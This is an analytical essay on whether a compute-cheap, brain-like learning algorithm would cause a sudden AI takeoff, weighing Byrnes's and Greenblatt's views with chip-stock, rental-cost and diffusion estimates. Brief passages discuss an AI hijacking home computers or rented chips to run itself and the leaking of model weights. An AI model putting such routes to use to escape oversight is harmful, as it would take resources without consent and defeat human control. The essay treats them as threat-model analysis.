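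The companies that build the leading models mostly use other people's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from the big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
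| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million, less than half of the chips that were probably running. The rest did other work, such as choosing the posts and adverts that people see on social media, generating video and running models from smaller developers.

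### Converting chips into brains

At peak speed, 15 million H100-equivalents perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing this by a brain's speed in FLOP/s gives the number of brains the chips could match. Dividing that number by the 7,305 days in 20 years gives the number of 20-year lifetimes of learning they could complete each day.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Brains matched by 15 million H100-equivalents | Lifetimes per day | Brains matched by 50 million |
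|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 150 million | 20,000 | 500 million |
| 10^15 | 15 million | 2,000 | 50 million |
| 10^17 | 150,000 | 20 | 500,000 |

Chips rarely reach peak speed on real workloads. At 40% of peak, which is more typical of training, every number in the table except the brain's speed would fall by a factor of 2.5.

On the other hand, AIs don't need sleep or weekends, so 15 million minds running all the time would work as many hours as 63 million people with 40-hour weeks. *Counting AGIs*, an essay estimating how many AGIs could run at first, says that 100 million AGIs as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. By that standard, the January stock would be enough to transform the economy if a brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s. At 10^17, it would supply about as many working hours as 630,000 people, roughly the workforce of one large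 company.

### The memory limit

These numbers assume that each mind fits in the memory of its share of the chips. If a mind needs one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it fills the memory of 1,250 H100s, however fast it runs. The January stock could then hold only 12,000 separate minds. Byrnes first estimated that a person stores 10 gigabytes, and later at most 100 gigabytes. Either estimate would allow far more minds.

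The table shows how many separate minds the stock of AI chips could both hold and run. Each number is the smaller of the limits set by memory and speed.

| Memory per mind | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 120 million | 15 million | 150,000 |
| 100 gigabytes | 12 million | 12 million | 150,000 |
| 100 terabytes | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

The largest entry is 10,000 times the smallest. Which of the three speeds is right matters a great deal if each mind needs only 10 gigabytes of memory, but not if each needs 100 terabytes, because memory then runs out first at all three speeds. Byrnes's hundredfold discount for not simulating neurons would lower the required speed to 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for 15 billion minds, but even at 10 gigabytes each, memory would limit the number to 120 million.

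The memory limit is somewhat too strict, since many newer chips have more memory than an H100. The H200 does arithmetic at a similar speed but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so a 100-terabyte mind would need about 700 H200s.

Copies of the same mind can share one set of connection strengths, which avoids most of the memory limit, but each copy still needs its own memory to keep track of what it is thinking. If that took one byte for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, each copy would need 100 gigabytes, and the stock of chips could hold up to about 12 million copies, a thousand times the number of separate minds it could hold.

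But copies would become less alike as they learned. If each one changed 1% of its connections while learning its job, storing the changes would take at least another terabyte per copy, and the stock of chips could hold only about a million copies. So the ability to keep learning while working, which Byrnes considers the most important feature, would use up some of the space saved by sharing. He would expect the changes to take far less space, for the same reasons he thinks all of a person's knowledge does.

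LLMs can already run in similar numbers. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly two billion, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold per year, it will reach about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for 135 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A brain-like algorithm therefore wouldn't necessarily allow more AI workers than LLMs do. The larger difference would be how little compute it took to train the first brain-like AI.

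### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing hardware beyond what a new algorithm needs. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the January stock of AI chips could do as much computation in 42 seconds as a brain does in 20 years of learning. Training a mind would take longer because later lessons build on earlier ones, but the comparison shows roughly how large the overhang would be.

The overhang matters more for brain-like AI than for LLMs because brain-like AI would need less training compute relative to the compute needed to run it. At the ratio Karnofsky suggested for LLM-like systems, a developer could reuse the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. At the human ratio, the same hardware could run only 20 copies. Running a large population would require other chips, so it matters who owns those chips and what they are being used for at the time.

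Some people have used the idea of an overhang to argue for building AGI sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that if AGI came early, takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang. In Byrnes's account of the reasoning, once someone has the algorithm, it can run almost at once on any suitable chip. Each year more people have more and better chips, so a later discovery would spread further and faster and would be harder for governments to coordinate on.

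Byrnes accepts the logic but gives it very little weight. He argued in January 2023 that if one gaming PC is enough for an AGI, the world already had far too many suitable computers for hurrying to prevent an overhang.

His reply answers the worry about coordination better than the worry about scale. If thousands of people can already build an AGI at home, another year of chip production hardly changes how hard they are to stop, but it multiplies the number of AGIs that could run. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could match 20 million brains, and two more years of growth at 2.6-fold a year would raise that to 135 million.

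Delay makes a bigger difference to coordination if brain-like AI needs more compute than Byrnes thinks. At 10^17 FLOP/s, an AGI would need about 100 H100s, and the world's capacity would grow from 200,000 minds to 1.4 million over the same two years. Hardware prices would also fall, so more organisations could afford to take part. Altman's argument is therefore stronger the more compute brain-like AI needs.

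Another problem with hurrying is that the race to build AGI is one of the main reasons the stock of AI chips grows so fast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI started the investment boom by launching ChatGPT in 2022, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled the next year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold per year since. If brain-like AI arrives after this boom, its overhang will be larger because developers tried to reach AGI quickly by another route.

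The growth may not last, in which case delay would add less. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the stock would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and the stock has so far grown slightly faster than that. But Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and says there is no guarantee that it will keep rising rapidly afterwards.

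### Could a new algorithm get the chips?

The chips in an overhang are already in use. Demand for AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, and leaders of most large AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. Anyone with a new algorithm would have to persuade the owners or current users to give up their chips.

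How hard this would be depends on what an AGI costs to run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024. Adding 30% gives roughly $2.50 an hour.

| What one AGI needs | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | a tenth of an H100 | $0.25 | $2,200 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 H100 | $2.50 | $22,000 |
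| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 H100s | $250 | $2.2 million |
| 100 terabytes, without sharing | 1,250 H100s | $3,100 | $27 million |

An AGI that did science as well as von Neumann for $2.50 an hour would earn far more than most of what the chips do now. Owners would readily switch their chips to running it, though existing work would delay the change. At $3,100 an hour, few uses would be worth the price, and most chips would probably continue their current work.

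These prices are for small customers. If many people wanted to run AGIs, they would bid the rent up towards the value of an AGI's work. Large blocks of chips are already hard to get at short notice, because developers such as OpenAI rent theirs on long contracts. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. Epoch AI thinks this may be well above the usual price. Even at $2.50 an hour, 1% of the January stock would cost $3.3 billion a year. A university group that found the algorithm could afford to run a few hundred AGIs at 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would need a rich partner to run a million.

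A large developer would face a much smaller obstacle. OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research and training in 2025, and it could move that half to a new algorithm without renting or buying more chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, those chips could run about 870,000 minds.

Stealing the computing time on a large scale would be difficult, because paying customers would soon notice if their chips stopped working for them, and the owners could cut the power. Home computers are easier targets because their owners watch them less closely. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, a freely available model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files on a visitor's computer, which falls far short of secretly running an AGI on the graphics card. Thousands of hijacked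 PCs would be useful only if each could hold a whole mind, because home internet connections are far too slow to split one mind across many machines.

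## Would a cheap learning algorithm cause a sudden takeoff?

If Byrnes is right about hardware, enough chips already exist to train and run brain-like AI in large numbers. A sudden takeoff also requires that little research remain after the first impressive version. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from that version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over two years at most. Greenblatt, who wrote the most detailed reply in the essay's comments, expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

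These ranges overlap, so a takeoff lasting one year would fit both. The two men disagree more about the period just before takeoff. Greenblatt expects people to build and use weaker versions of the new AI first, while Byrnes expects almost nobody to pay attention to it.

### A long climb before anyone notices

Imitating human text makes an LLM useful early on, but Byrnes thinks it also keeps the model close to what people already know. A brain-like method would not get that early usefulness from imitation. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having grown up with a grammatical language to copy, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical language would not invent one.

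He argues that a brain-like system would need nearly all the parts of a superintelligence before it could use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Any obstacle to superintelligence that he can think of would also have stopped the system from getting that far. He points to AlphaZero, whose designers had to do a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it.

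Developers could then easily improve the system by giving it more neurons, running it faster, making it more curious, or copying it and letting the copies share what they learned. Byrnes pictures "an army of a million" sped-up von Neumanns who might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked, but would understand it better than any human expert after a day of study.

If training takes two weeks, a team could fit about 50 consecutive runs into two years. Byrnes doesn't rule out a single run going from the first impressive result to superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. He also doubts that the developers would release anything in between, because they wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. A group with a big lead and a secret method could choose to go slowly, but he expects this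 to add months at best.

Part of this argument depends on Byrnes measuring takeoff from when the new AI first does something that LLMs can't. LLMs have improved a great deal since he wrote, so a new method now has to outdo systems that help prove famous conjectures. It would therefore be closer to superintelligence when people first noticed it, which makes a short takeoff by his definition more likely. But the jump from the best existing AI would also be smaller, and the world would already be used to very capable machines.

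### Fast progress without self-improvement

Older arguments for a sudden takeoff usually relied on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at AI research and improves itself again. Byrnes thinks this could happen but doesn't need it. He explains why with a ratio from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

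Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. A takeoff can be fast because the effort is enormous or because the AI is easy to improve.

By Byrnes's account, AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, needs millions of person-years of research to cross the gap that he thinks needs at most 30. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, but two million person-years would take a million researchers, and only AI could supply that many. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that when AI can fully automate a company's research, the company could run 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, which is the labour of about a million people.

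Byrnes expects brain-like AI to start doing excellent AI research only near the end of takeoff, which would shorten an already short period. He thinks Yudkowsky has overemphasized this stage, because an AI that good at research would have gained the ability by learning to figure things out in general, and so the most important change would already have happened.

### Cruder versions on bigger computers

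Greenblatt agrees that AI could go far beyond human level, but objects that the first version of a new method is rarely efficient. An early version 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, run on a very large cluster, could already beat top experts at some narrower tasks. He therefore expects someone to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

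He holds this view even if the learning algorithm has a simple core. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet researchers took years to get from the basic idea to the models of 2025. He also thinks the brain looks considerably more complicated than an LLM.

He expects developers to combine the new method with what they already have. They could attach it to an LLM, or train it with 10^26 FLOP to imitate the best human data, far more imitation than any person does. The hybrid would be useful before the pure version was, and progress would build on existing trends. Adding reinforcement learning to ordinary LLM pretraining had roughly this effect, speeding up progress without immediately making earlier models irrelevant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the release of the first reasoning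 models in 2024, which were trained this way.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas a learner built to imitate would start repeating his words in similar situations. Byrnes thinks adding that reflex to Alice's brain would make her learn less. Predicting what Bob would say is useful, but Byrnes considers that a different skill from imitation. Greenblatt replies that it doesn't matter whether the process is called imitation if human data still helps the system reach human level sooner.

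Another commenter suggested that learning from people could slow a brain-like AI for the same reason that Byrnes expects imitation to limit LLMs. A learner can quickly reach the edge of what people know through lessons and books, but then has to make discoveries itself. This seems a stronger objection than the one about imitation, because it applies even if Byrnes is right about Alice.

### How much compute separates skilled from superhuman?

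AlphaZero is Byrnes's main example of an AI passing quickly through the human range, and Greenblatt tried to measure its speed in standard deviations of human skill. If skill follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of people, and someone two above is better than 98%. The best of several hundred thousand Go players would be about 4.5 above.

Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero-like systems gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. He based this partly on a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to slightly better than the best. He counts that as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations from 2.7 times the compute, or about 4.5 per tenfold increase. He thinks this figure is too high, because a larger version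 of the program apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels.

Once AI matches top human professionals, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in "effective compute" (hardware plus the equivalent gain from better algorithms) to raise its skill by only about 1.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models improved by a similar amount from each version to the next. Greenblatt stresses that the uncertainty is huge. In his model, each tenfold increase also lets developers run three times as many copies, each 25% faster, so the gain in skill is only part of the benefit.

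A skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman one is 7.5 above it, a difference of 5.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s standard deviations, going from the first level to the second takes 10^(5.5/s) times as much compute. If s is 1.2, that is 4.6 orders of magnitude, or about 38,000 times as much.

The table shows what these rates imply for AI if reaching skilled human level takes either 20 years of a brain's computation at 10^14 FLOP/s or 1,000 times as much.

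| Level and rate of improvement | FLOP if as efficient as the brain | FLOP if 1,000 times less efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Strongly superhuman, at 4 per tenfold increase | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Strongly superhuman, at 2 per tenfold increase | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^28 |
| Strongly superhuman, at 1.2 per tenfold increase | 2.3 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^30 |

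If the new method is as efficient as the brain from the start and improves like AlphaZero, even a strongly superhuman system would take less compute than Grok 4 did. A large developer could go from skilled to superhuman as soon as it moved its chips to the new method. At 1.2 per tenfold increase, the strongly superhuman system would need about five times Grok 4's compute, which is within reach of the biggest companies but not of a university group. The last entry in the table is 4,600 times Grok 4's compute, which nobody could supply soon, so progress would have to wait for better algorithms.

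Neither rate is a good guide to brain-like AI. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, which make fast progress easier. The lower rate comes from LLMs, which Byrnes considers the wrong kind of AI. Greenblatt himself cites evidence for faster progress. From the correlation between brain size and IQ, he estimates that making a brain ten times larger would raise its IQ by about 4 standard deviations, once its designers had solved any problems the extra size caused. He can "easily imagine" AI passing through the human range at 4 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which he thinks would take months or perhaps weeks.

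His own forecast is also fast. He estimates that effective compute ordinarily grows about 15-fold per year, so a gain of 4.6 orders of magnitude would take almost four years. But he expects six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, and at that rate the same gain would take about nine months. Most of the extra warning in his forecast therefore comes before full automation.

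### What would slow the climb?

Christiano's argument that someone usually finds a worse version before a better one applies to any kind of AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) adds that a slightly worse version of a superintelligence would already transform the world. He therefore expects world output to double within four years, or grow about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 discussion starts from Christiano's view that they disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligence exists.

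A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. The essay describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of it. In the model, AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

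Byrnes lists easy ways to improve an AI, such as making it bigger or faster and running more copies. Supporters of Christiano's view can object that developers could do this *before* the AI reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still does badly. Byrnes replies that progress can be gradual only if something specific slows it down. He can't think of a bottleneck that would let an AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. If researchers got stuck, they could also consult some 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works.

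Greenblatt suggests that the thousandfold gap in efficiency could be the bottleneck. Closing it would take a lot of research, and until then developers' progress would depend on how fast they could get more chips. Byrnes can answer that a system this inefficient wouldn't impress anyone unless somebody spent heavily on training it, which few people would do for an obscure method. But investors have paid for very large experiments since LLMs succeeded, so a promising result on a small computer might attract enough funding.

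The commenter who raised the limits of human knowledge proposed a different bottleneck, that engineers might discover the brain's method piece by piece over many years. Evolution works in small steps, each of which had to help the animal that inherited it, so if the method combines, say, 20 innovations, each should have been useful before the next arrived. Someone else replied that engineers would be copying a finished machine. A modern steam engine developed from cruder ones that worked, but someone who copies its parts in an arbitrary order may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes accepts there may be many parts, but thinks developers would need them all before the AI impressed anyone.

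The evolutionary argument shows that partial versions were useful to animals, but they may not be useful to a company that can already sell an LLM. A program that learned as well as a mouse might earn very little. It would still be a major scientific result, and AI researchers would be unlikely to ignore it. The argument therefore counts more against Byrnes's claim that the method would stay obscure than against his claim that it would stay unprofitable.

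Greenblatt gives a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with less than 32 H100s' worth of compute goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. Byrnes's view allows for more time and more chips, so the 3% isn't Greenblatt's probability that Byrnes is right. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that a sudden jump, equal to at least two years of normal progress, happens before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one happens at any point before AI far exceeds human level. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate the possibility of such a jump.

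### AI systems that look for the algorithm

LLMs might discover the new method themselves, which could speed up the search long before anyone builds brain-like AI. In 2025, Byrnes expected LLMs to help researchers much as search engines and programming tools do, not to become researchers themselves. That comparison is now out of date at the leading companies.

Anthropic began publishing figures on AI's role in its own research and development in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully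 autonomously. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did them and rated how much of the work was automated, so the figures would be too high if Claude overestimated its own contribution.

METR followed in November with an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which lacked most of its key evidence because Anthropic had removed details that could help competitors. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed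 the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

The result surprised some experts. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, though she calls this a naive extrapolation (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

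However, improving LLMs faster is a different task from finding a new kind of learning. Researchers can check within hours or days whether a change to an LLM's code helps, but choosing a new research direction requires judging ideas that may not produce results for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on both kinds of work for METR. One task was to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

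Byrnes's other reply is that it doesn't much matter who makes the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with the world after it. That is reasonable when asking how dangerous brain-like AI would be, but for takeoff it matters a great deal whether a million AI researchers are already at work when the new method appears. If they divided the work perfectly, they could do 30 person-years of research in about 16 minutes. The remaining delay would come almost entirely from training runs and other steps that they couldn't do in parallel.

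### Would experiments be the bottleneck?

AI researchers can write code quickly, but they still need chips to test their ideas. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding therefore moves the delay to hardware and checking. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't check the finding.

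Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two inputs with a formula that Greenblatt had proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times the labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast if compute stayed the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grew tenfold. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he counts that growth in compute, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%. He says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula. The formula assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat, so it leaves out the ceiling that progress would hit if researchers ran out of useful work to do without more experiments.

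Limits on experiments would slow takeoff much less in the world Byrnes expects than in the one Greenblatt expects, because testing Byrnes's algorithm would take so little compute. OpenAI used half of its chips for research and training in 2025. If matching a brain takes 10^14 FLOP/s, those chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could do the computation for about 500 human lifetimes of learning each day. Researchers would then run short of good ideas before they ran short of chips. If early versions were 1,000 times less efficient, the same chips could do one lifetime's worth every two days, and researchers would have to ration full-length tests.

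The size of the computer can also affect which ideas look good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the finding by Gundlach's team that the biggest advances in LLM training helped large runs much more than small ones. The team estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer. Many AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips might therefore make slower progress than past gains would lead us to expect.

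Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Researchers with larger computers may find methods that nobody could have recognised on smaller ones, so past discoveries may be a poor guide to how many remain. An advance that would cut compute needs by a factor of 3 today might cut them by a factor of 100 if researchers found it later and used it in bigger runs. If the brain's method works like this, companies with large clusters will probably find it first, as Greenblatt expects. But the longer they take to find it, the bigger the sudden improvement could be.

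### What would tell the two pictures apart?

The clearest early sign that Greenblatt is right would be a company using 10^25 FLOP or more to train a system that learned largely without imitating people and could do important work that LLMs couldn't. If the compute needed then fell over several years, the world would have the warning he predicts. Byrnes would expect the first such system to need only a few chips, or, if it needed many, a version that needed only a few to follow soon after.

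Researchers could also check whether partial copies of the brain's method are useful. The game-playing agents that learn from imagined experience have so far improved with each generation, which is mild evidence for gradual progress. If neuroscientists came to agree on theories of the cortex but those theories kept failing to produce practical gains, that would fit Byrnes's view that the parts work only together.

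Researchers can now measure how quickly performance improves with compute. They could train a series of agents from scratch in an unfamiliar game, choose the best network size for each compute budget, and compare the results with human players. A jump through the human range would be more plausible if agents improved by about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute across many tasks, and less plausible if they improved by about 1. The tasks would need to be much more varied than Go for us to learn much about general intelligence from them.

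The huge investment in AI is weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be sudden. Greenblatt thinks it favours gradual progress by about two to one, because people who expected a sudden takeoff generally didn't predict this investment. Someone who started with equal odds would now give a sudden takeoff one chance in three. But the investment has gone into LLMs, and Byrnes can accept that LLMs improve gradually while expecting a different method to overtake them.

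His view is harder to test because, even if a learning algorithm that needs little compute exists, the world will look much as it would without one until someone finds the last important piece. In June 2025 he guessed that the discovery was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, so several more years without it wouldn't count much against his view. The most informative warning would be a small program, built on a theory of the cortex, that learned to see, move and use simple language with one method and no human text to imitate. He estimates that superintelligence could follow within two years, or within weeks.

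## Who could build such a system, and how fast would it spread?

If someone showed that a brain-like program worked, the price of a training run would partly determine how many others could repeat it. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Prices vary between sellers. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gives Amazon's price as $5.97.

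The table assumes that each H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, performing about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.

| Training compute | H100-hours | H100s needed for 100 days | Rent | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes's estimate) | 14,000 | 6 | $42,000 | A well-off hobbyist |
| 10^24 FLOP (Cotra's lifetime anchor) | 690,000 | 290 | $2.1 million | A start-up or a well-funded laboratory |
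| 10^26 FLOP (the most that Anthropic usually used) | 69 million | 29,000 | $210 million | A large company or a state |

These prices cover one successful run. Someone still looking for the method might first need a hundred failed runs, which would cost $4.2 million at Byrnes's figure, while an imitator with working code might need only one run.

For a project costing $42,000, about the price of a new car, chips would run short before money did. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that the supply of rental GPUs had "gone to zero". If 1% of the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents became available, they could support about 86,000 projects at once at 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, 1,700 at 10^24, or 17 at 10^26. Hobbyists could also avoid the rental market, since 19 RTX 4090s running at 40% of peak speed would perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

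Byrnes's guess that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence is therefore plausible at his compute figure, if enough people have the skill. But that figure is for human-level AI. Even if the algorithm were as efficient as a brain and improved at the faster of Greenblatt's AlphaZero-like rates, training a strongly superhuman system would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That would cost $3 million, and the same 1% of chips could run only about 1,200 of these projects at a time.

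### Why the largest developers usually get there first

When training gets cheaper, small developers can do more, but so can large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance p, such as test accuracy. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

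Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. A large developer can therefore reach a new ability first, and has moved further ahead by the time a hobbyist can afford it.

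For example, a company that spends $210 million spends 5,000 times as much as a hobbyist with $42,000, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more. At Greenblatt's rates of 1.2 to 4 standard deviations of skill per tenfold increase in compute, the company's AI would be 4 to 15 standard deviations better than the hobbyist's. If skill rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, a new algorithm that both can use would improve both AIs equally and leave the gap unchanged.

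Ordinary progress also gives the world some time before an ability becomes cheap to train. MIRI expects the compute needed to match an earlier model to fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. If the price of renting compute stays the same and the 20-fold fall repeats every year, an ability that costs $210 million to train would cost $42,000 in just under three years. The same drop would take about 12 years at 2-fold a year and 1.6 years at 200-fold. A discovery of the kind Byrnes expects would make the whole reduction available as soon as the method became public.

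Rising GPU rental prices have recently slowed this process. The price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so a fixed budget bought less computation on the same chip.

### When a lead doesn't help

A lead in compute matters less when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a thousand times more compute would now barely improve performance on that task. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up in such cases. A large developer could still run far more minds at once. If a mind needs one H100, a group with six of them could run six minds, while OpenAI's research and training chips could run about 870,000.

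The model also works differently if a small group makes the discovery. Pilz's team first assume that every developer gets each improvement at the same time, then argue that large companies will often find improvements first because they can hire the best researchers. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a small group might well make the discovery, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones.

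Such a group could go well past human level if Byrnes is right about compute. For $2.1 million, it could train a system using 50 times the compute he thinks human level requires. Once a large company learned the method, it could outspend the group a hundredfold, so the group's lead would matter mainly if the group kept the method secret or if takeoff lasted only weeks.

Byrnes's other objection applies even if large companies stay ahead. He argues that whether an AI could cause a catastrophe depends mostly on its absolute ability, not on how it compares with the best AI. He thinks one or a few AGIs that do science as well as von Neumann could probably cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. In that case, better AI elsewhere helps only if somebody uses it to prevent the disaster or limit the damage.

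### Ideas, code, weights and skill

Someone could copy a new kind of AI by starting from the idea behind it, the working code or the trained system, each of which spreads in a different way.

An idea can spread through a paper, a talk or an employee who changes jobs. Rivals may also find it independently, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with their faster algorithms for 3-SAT. If AI systems do much of the search for new ideas, a company can't assume that it will be the only one with a secret idea for long, especially once rivals have seen an impressive result and know there is something to find.

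Someone who has working code can copy a method without rediscovering its details. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says the people most likely to find the new method are researchers who play with toy models and post their papers and programs online. They might publish most of what a copier needs before anyone understands its importance. Large companies now publish much less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think efficiency improvements at the leading companies now spread mainly when staff move between them.

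A model's trained weights, or parameters, let someone run it without training it. How easily they leak depends partly on their size. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home connection speed, 10 gigabytes of weights would take about 13 minutes to copy, 100 gigabytes a little over two hours, and 100 terabytes three months. If Byrnes is right about how little information people store, the weights of a brain-like AI would be unusually hard to guard.

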